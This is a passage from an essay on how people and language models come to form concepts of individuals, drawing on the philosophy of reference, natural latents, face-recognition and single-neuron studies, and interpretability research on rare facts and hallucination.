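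Gareth Evans showed in 1973 that an unbroken chain isn't enough either. "Madagascar" apparently began as a name for part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and applied it to the island. The chain behind today's use of the name leads back to the mainland, yet people use it to refer to the island. Evans proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information its users associate with it. This brings reference closer to the redundancy criterion, since nearly everything people now associate with "Madagascar" comes from the island. But a duplicate island elsewhere would match that information just as well without being its source.

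## Which individuals get a concept, and how many encounters it takes

Millions of people use the name "Madagascar", but hardly anyone has thought about a particular pebble on one of its beaches. Yet each pebble passes the same tests as the Moon. It is rigid and keeps its shape, so it has the same two latents as a chair.

Caesar's last breath was a problem for the redundancy criterion because people can think about it even though it left no usable redundant information. Individual pebbles pose the opposite problem, because each carries plenty of redundant information but almost nobody has a concept of any particular one.

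### Far more latents than concepts

A shingle beach one kilometre long, 20 metres wide and a metre deep holds roughly 350 million pebbles about 4 cm across. The lack of a concept for each pebble doesn't contradict the criterion, which doesn't require every piece of redundant information to have a concept. But the theory fits each pebble as well as it fits the Moon, so it doesn't explain why people have a concept of the Moon.

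Robert Adragna raised a similar problem when he asked which of the many natural latents in a dataset an advanced AI system would learn. N dogs form 2^N different groups, and he argued that each group has its own latent. For the dogs with three legs and grey fur, it would be "dog" plus three legs plus grey fur. No system could learn all of these, so he wanted a principle that picks out the ones it does learn.

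Most of these groups probably don't have a latent of their own. If a fair lottery picks a hundred dogs, meeting one of them won't help anyone predict the next beyond what they already knew about dogs in general, even if all hundred happen to dislike thunder. Similarly, if Alice and Bob both happened to paint the same patch of their pictures purple, that patch wouldn't belong to the latent, because neither picture gave any reason to expect purple there in the other.

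The problem remains for groups selected by a rule. If a shelter takes only three-legged grey dogs and a visitor doesn't know this, the first dog she sees will help her predict the second. With 20 yes-or-no traits, a rule could require, forbid or ignore each one, so there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules.

Children who learn a word from a handful of examples can't be considering all of these rules. Picking one rule out of 3.5 billion takes about 32 bits, and an example that a parent labels "dog" or "not a dog" gives at most 1 bit, so a child who treated all the rules as equally likely would need at least 32 examples. Something has to rule out nearly all the rules beforehand. Redundancy can't do this alone, because a group chosen by any of these rules could have its own latent.

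### Large latents and small ones

Wentworth has suggested how an agent might choose. In the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents*, a commenter objected that real-world agents end up with an enormous number of latents and want to ignore nearly all of them. The commenter thought natural latents risked drawing attention to things as unimportant as an obscure species of microbe.

Wentworth replied that some latents cover much more of the world than others. One cat's genome matters in a much smaller region of space and time than the features all cats share, so it is much less likely to matter to any particular agent. He added that an agent can override this expectation if it knows it will often be near that cat.

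This seems right about most pebbles and most cats. It also fits the Moon, provided that the region includes the Moon's records, since moonlight reaches everyone on Earth who can see. But the size of the region is a rough guide at best. No one has a concept of a particular cubic kilometre of rock deep in the Earth's mantle, though it is far larger than any cat, while the Koh-i-Noor diamond is famous despite being about as big as one of the pebbles on the beach. Whether people get a concept of something presumably depends on how likely the information is to reach somebody who can use it, and size is only one of the things that affect this.

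Limited memory alone does not give the same result. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent in a complicated world can't remember everything or know in advance what it will have to predict, so it should keep the smallest summary of whatever might turn out to be relevant. On the beach, even that summary would include the shapes of 350 million pebbles, because each pebble's shape now is relevant to its shape next week.

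They admit that this argument doesn't explain concepts of dogs either. The typical dog genome alone is about 1.2 gigabytes, and people who have never seen any of it still think of dogs as having a common nature. They say it is an open research question why it helps to use a latent without knowing its value.

### What a second encounter is worth

The pebble's shape is redundant across its time-slices, but most observers encounter very few of them. If the parts are one person's encounters with the pebble, there is usually only one part, so the shape can't be redundant across parts, just as with the species that has one specimen.

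A simple calculation shows why the second encounter matters so much. Suppose that describing an unfamiliar object takes k bits. An observer can describe it afresh at every encounter, or she can store the description once and afterwards just note which stored object she has met. If she has M objects in store, each of these notes takes log₂ M bits. For n encounters, the two methods cost

nk and k + n log₂ M.

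With k = 200 and M = 1,024, each note takes 10 bits, and the totals are:

| Encounters | Describing the object every time | Storing it once and referring back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 bits | 210 bits |
| 2 | 400 bits | 220 bits |
| 10 | 2,000 bits | 300 bits |

Storing an object is not quite worthwhile if the observer never meets it again, but it is well worthwhile by the second encounter. In this example, she should store anything that she expects to meet at least 0.053 more times on average. If she picked up 100 random pebbles a day from the beach for a year, she would have about one chance in 10,000 of picking up a given pebble again, so it wouldn't be worth storing. If she took the pebble home as a paperweight, she would soon have a concept of it, although its latents would be the same as before.

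People seem to represent ordinary pebbles as individuals, but only briefly. In *The Reviewing of Object Files*, Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs (1992) proposed that the visual system opens a temporary file for an object in view and updates it as the object moves or changes. Someone turning a pebble over in her hand sees many of its time-slices, and an object file could hold what they share. She presumably loses the file soon after she throws the pebble back.

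The calculation leaves out how much the observer cares about each prediction. A man may step on the same paving stone every morning for ten years without forming a concept of it, but always remember a stranger who once pulled him out of a river. The commenter in the exchange about cats made a similar point about a mouse, which has to avoid the cat from the first encounter, not just from the fifth. One could weight each bit by its usefulness, but then the agent's needs would help determine which individuals get a concept.

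### How much depends on the observer

Wentworth calls his approach "territory-first". His example in *The Plan*, his 2025 update on this research, is a gas whose energy, volume and number of particles summarise everything that could help predict its later motion. This is true whatever sort of mind observes the gas. Concepts of individuals seem to lack this independence from the observer if they depend on what someone happens to meet and care about.

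Wentworth and Lorell partly answer this by comparing concept formation to taking books off a shelf that the environment has stocked, meaning that the agent chooses among concepts it didn't create. Similarly, a pebble's shape doesn't depend on anyone's interest in it, and two people who got to know the pebble would learn the same shape.

This saves a conditional form of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which observers who have the right encounters with an individual form similar concepts of it and other observers may form none. But Wentworth originally also conjectured that natural summaries are the objects and concepts people ordinarily use. For individuals, one can't predict from the environment alone which summaries people will use, because they form concepts of very few of the individuals they could learn about.

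Even observers with the same encounters might use different latents. *How We Picture Bayesian Agents* gives the example of a biased die. One agent could explain the rolls by an unknown bias, while another could treat them as rolls with complicated correlations. Both would make the same predictions. Similarly, someone could store many views of a woman's face without grouping them as views of one woman.

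*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, by Wentworth and Lorell, reports a small test of whether learners converge. Lorell ran a standard clustering program twice on four measurements of each of about 150 iris flowers, starting from different initial guesses. On its own, each flower's cluster label had an entropy of about 1.57 bits. Knowing the label from the other run reduced this to 0.22 bits, so the two runs mostly found the same clusters. The agreement was somewhat better than the theory guaranteed, since its limits on the remaining uncertainty were 0.37 bits in one direction and 0.44 in the other, even ignoring slight differences between the two models' predictions.

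But both runs used the same flowers. Another objection in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* was that two agents hardly ever have the same data. If one agent has learned something from data the other lacks, the other may have no variable for it, which makes it hard for the first to pass on its value. Wentworth agreed that the result was oversimplified in this respect. He also listed as an open question when and why one agent uses a latent that another doesn't.

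This is normal for concepts of individuals. Bob has never met Alice's grandmother, so he has no latent from which Alice could work out her own. She can still give him one by saying "my grandmother", since he already knows what people are like and can start a new entry for this one. The entry will be nearly empty, but he can add to it as she tells him more.

### Forty photographs of two women

If repeated encounters build concepts of individuals, people should be much better at recognising someone they know than at seeing that several views of a stranger show the same person. Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Variability in Photos of the Same Face* by asking viewers to sort 40 photographs, 20 of each of two Dutch celebrities, into a separate pile for each person shown.

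British viewers who didn't know the women typically made seven or eight piles. One made 16, and none made the correct two. Nearly all Dutch viewers who knew the women sorted the photographs correctly or came close.

The British viewers rarely put both women in the same pile. Instead, they mistook changes in one woman's hair, expression or lighting for differences between people. In terms of the dog model, they treated variation between occasions (σ²) as variation between individuals (τ²).

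The photographs did contain enough information to sort them well. In *Telling Faces Together*, Andrews, Jenkins and colleagues (2015) gave viewers a similar task and told some of them how many people there were. Those viewers were highly accurate. The others apparently needed to know how many latents to look for, because redundancy within each woman's photographs helps only a viewer who considers grouping them together. In ordinary life, we usually have other information that settles which views to group, such as seeing a person continuously as she turns her head or hearing several people use the same name for her.

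People seem to learn more from different views than from repeats of the same view. In *Exemplar Variance Supports Robust Learning of Facial Identity*, Murphy, Ipser and colleagues (2015) compared people who saw many photographs of a new face with people who saw a few photographs repeatedly, for the same total time. The first group was better at recognising the face in photographs neither group had seen.

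The model for dogs would suggest this if we replace dogs with photographs and the kind's average with a person's typical appearance. If photographs vary independently around that appearance with variance σ², six photographs shown 16 times each would leave an error variance of σ²/6, while 96 different photographs would reduce it to σ²/96.

People learn many faces in this way. Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How Many Faces Do People Know?*, estimated that their participants knew about 5,000 on average, with a range from roughly 1,000 to 10,000. These individual concepts cover only a tiny fraction of the faces that someone living in a large city will have seen.

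### Neurons that respond to one person

Brain recordings provide more direct evidence that a single internal variable can connect very different records of one individual. *Invariant Visual Representation by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) studied eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures.

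One neuron responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston but hardly at all to about 80 pictures of other people, animals and buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her masked as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her written name. The name looks nothing like her face, so the patient must have learned that they belong together.

The researchers could show each patient only about a hundred pictures, so they couldn't establish that a neuron responded to just one person. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) estimated in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* that such a neuron probably responds to between 50 and 150 of the things the patient can recognise. If so, a concept of one person would correspond to a pattern across many neurons.

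Familiarity makes these responses more likely. *Human Medial Temporal Lobe Neurons Respond Preferentially to Personally Relevant Images* (Viskontas, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2009) reports more selective responses to patients' relatives, the patients themselves and the experimenters than to celebrities or strangers. This fits Wentworth's exception for repeated encounters, but the study can't separate frequency from importance, because relatives are usually both familiar and important. The patients had known the experimenters only for a short time, so a few meetings may be enough if they are long and varied, and perhaps if the person matters to what happens next.

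### How often a language model must read about something

The natural abstraction hypothesis also applies to AI systems. Language models have an advantage as test subjects because researchers with access to the training text can count how often it mentions something.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic looked for concepts inside the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained a second network to break the model's internal activity into a large set of components, called features, many of which corresponded to recognisable things such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own feature. The more common ones usually did, and a larger set of features included rarer ones. They estimated that something appearing once in a billion words or word fragments would get its own feature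 only in a set of about a billion features.

This threshold depends partly on the method used to find features. The model could name every London borough, but even the team's largest set of features covered only about 60% of them. A missing feature therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) used a different measure in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They tested whether one simple transformation could turn a model's representation of any country, for example, into that of its capital. Such transformations worked reliably once the paired names had appeared together in the training data about one or two thousand times, depending on the model, and sometimes with fewer. The two models tested are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may need fewer mentions. The measure also concerns relations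 between things, so it doesn't show how many mentions a single individual needs.

Variety seems to matter for language models, as it does for people learning faces. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught them to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Models that read a single biography of each person many times could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only about 10% of the test questions correctly. When the models instead read five biographies of each person, with different wording and sentence orders, they answered about 97% correctly.

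The first model had stored the facts in a form it could use only when continuing the original text. The model trained on varied biographies connected the facts directly with the person's name. That is closer to having a concept of the person, since the facts are available wherever the name appears. Varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about others who had only one. So a model can learn from well-documented people how to store facts about obscure ones, much as a learner can use familiar kinds to generalise from a single example of a new kind.

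### Facts that appear once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) derive a link between rare facts and false statements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They consider facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing other people's doesn't help you predict a new person's. Their central quantity is the singleton rate, the share of statements in the training text that give a fact found nowhere else in it.

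Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, with 20 million people's birthdays appearing once each and 10 million people's appearing eight times each. The singleton rate is then 20 million out of 100 million, or 20%.

The singleton rate estimates how many birthdays are missing from the text. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person, so the remaining text no longer contains their birthday. A new statement from the same source would likewise have about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday the model had never read. This method goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

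Suppose the model produces statements about birthdays in roughly the same proportions as its source, and never declines to give a date. About 20% of its statements will concern people whose birthdays it hasn't read, and a guess among 365 dates will be wrong about 99.7% of the time. So at least about 20% of its statements will be wrong. The theorem itself subtracts some small terms, including one for how poorly the model's probabilities match the source.

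The weak redundancy condition also tests whether information survives the removal of one part. If each statement counts as a part, a birthday stated eight times meets the condition, but one stated only once does not. The singleton rate therefore measures how much of a text consists of facts that lack even this minimal redundancy.

However, the guaranteed errors concern birthdays that weren't in the training data. The model might have memorised the singletons, the birthdays that appeared once, perfectly, since a single mention can be enough to learn a fact. The theorem also doesn't make false statements unavoidable, because a model can say that it doesn't know. The authors argue that models guess partly because most tests give no credit for that answer.

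A model that declines to answer questions about obscure individuals needs some way to tell them from well-known ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined questions about people by default, but features that responded to familiar names suppressed this default. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan because his name triggered this suppression. The name of Michael Batkin, an invented person, didn't trigger it, so the model said it didn't know who he was. When the researchers interfered with these features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

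The same mechanism can fail without interference. The model recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but when asked for one of his papers, it gave the title of a famous paper he hadn't written. It had learned enough about him to treat him as a known person, but not enough to answer the question. Like Bob's entry for Alice's grandmother, a concept of an individual can exist with little information in it.

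### Whether different models agree

If redundancy produces shared concepts, models trained on different texts should agree more about individuals with many records. Suppose two developers each train a model on half of all documents, chosen independently. If the first model's training data contains a fact, the chance that the second's does too is 50% when the fact appears in only one document and about 99.9% when it appears in ten.

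Direct tests of this prediction on rare individuals seem to be scarce, and the evidence on agreement is mixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) analysed one model several times with the kind of feature-finding method that Templeton and colleagues used, changing only the random starting point. In a set of about 131,000 features, only around 30% appeared in every run they compared. Two sets of features can therefore differ even when they come from the same model, which makes it hard to use this method to measure agreement between models about rare individuals.

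Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of many language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models can share errors because they learn from overlapping texts and often have similar designs, much as chroniclers who copied the same source can repeat its errors.

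### Mentions of a thing and the thing itself

A more general difficulty with using language models to test the redundancy criterion is that the number of times a text mentions something measures the redundancy of its records, which can differ greatly from redundancy in the thing itself. A farmer who lived to 90 in a remote village had as many time-slices as a film star of the same age, and her neighbours had a detailed concept of her, but her name may never have appeared in a language model's training data. Sherlock Holmes had no time-slices, yet models have learned more about him than about almost any real detective.

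A model's lack of a concept of a particular pebble doesn't tell us much about why people lack one. People have come across pebbles and mostly ignored them, while the model was trained only on what people wrote, so it encounters only the individuals they chose to write about.

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment shows how much the two kinds of redundancy can differ. The five biographies of each invented person stated the same facts in different words, so together they contained no more evidence about the person than one of them did. But the model needed the rewording to answer questions about the person rather than only recite the text.
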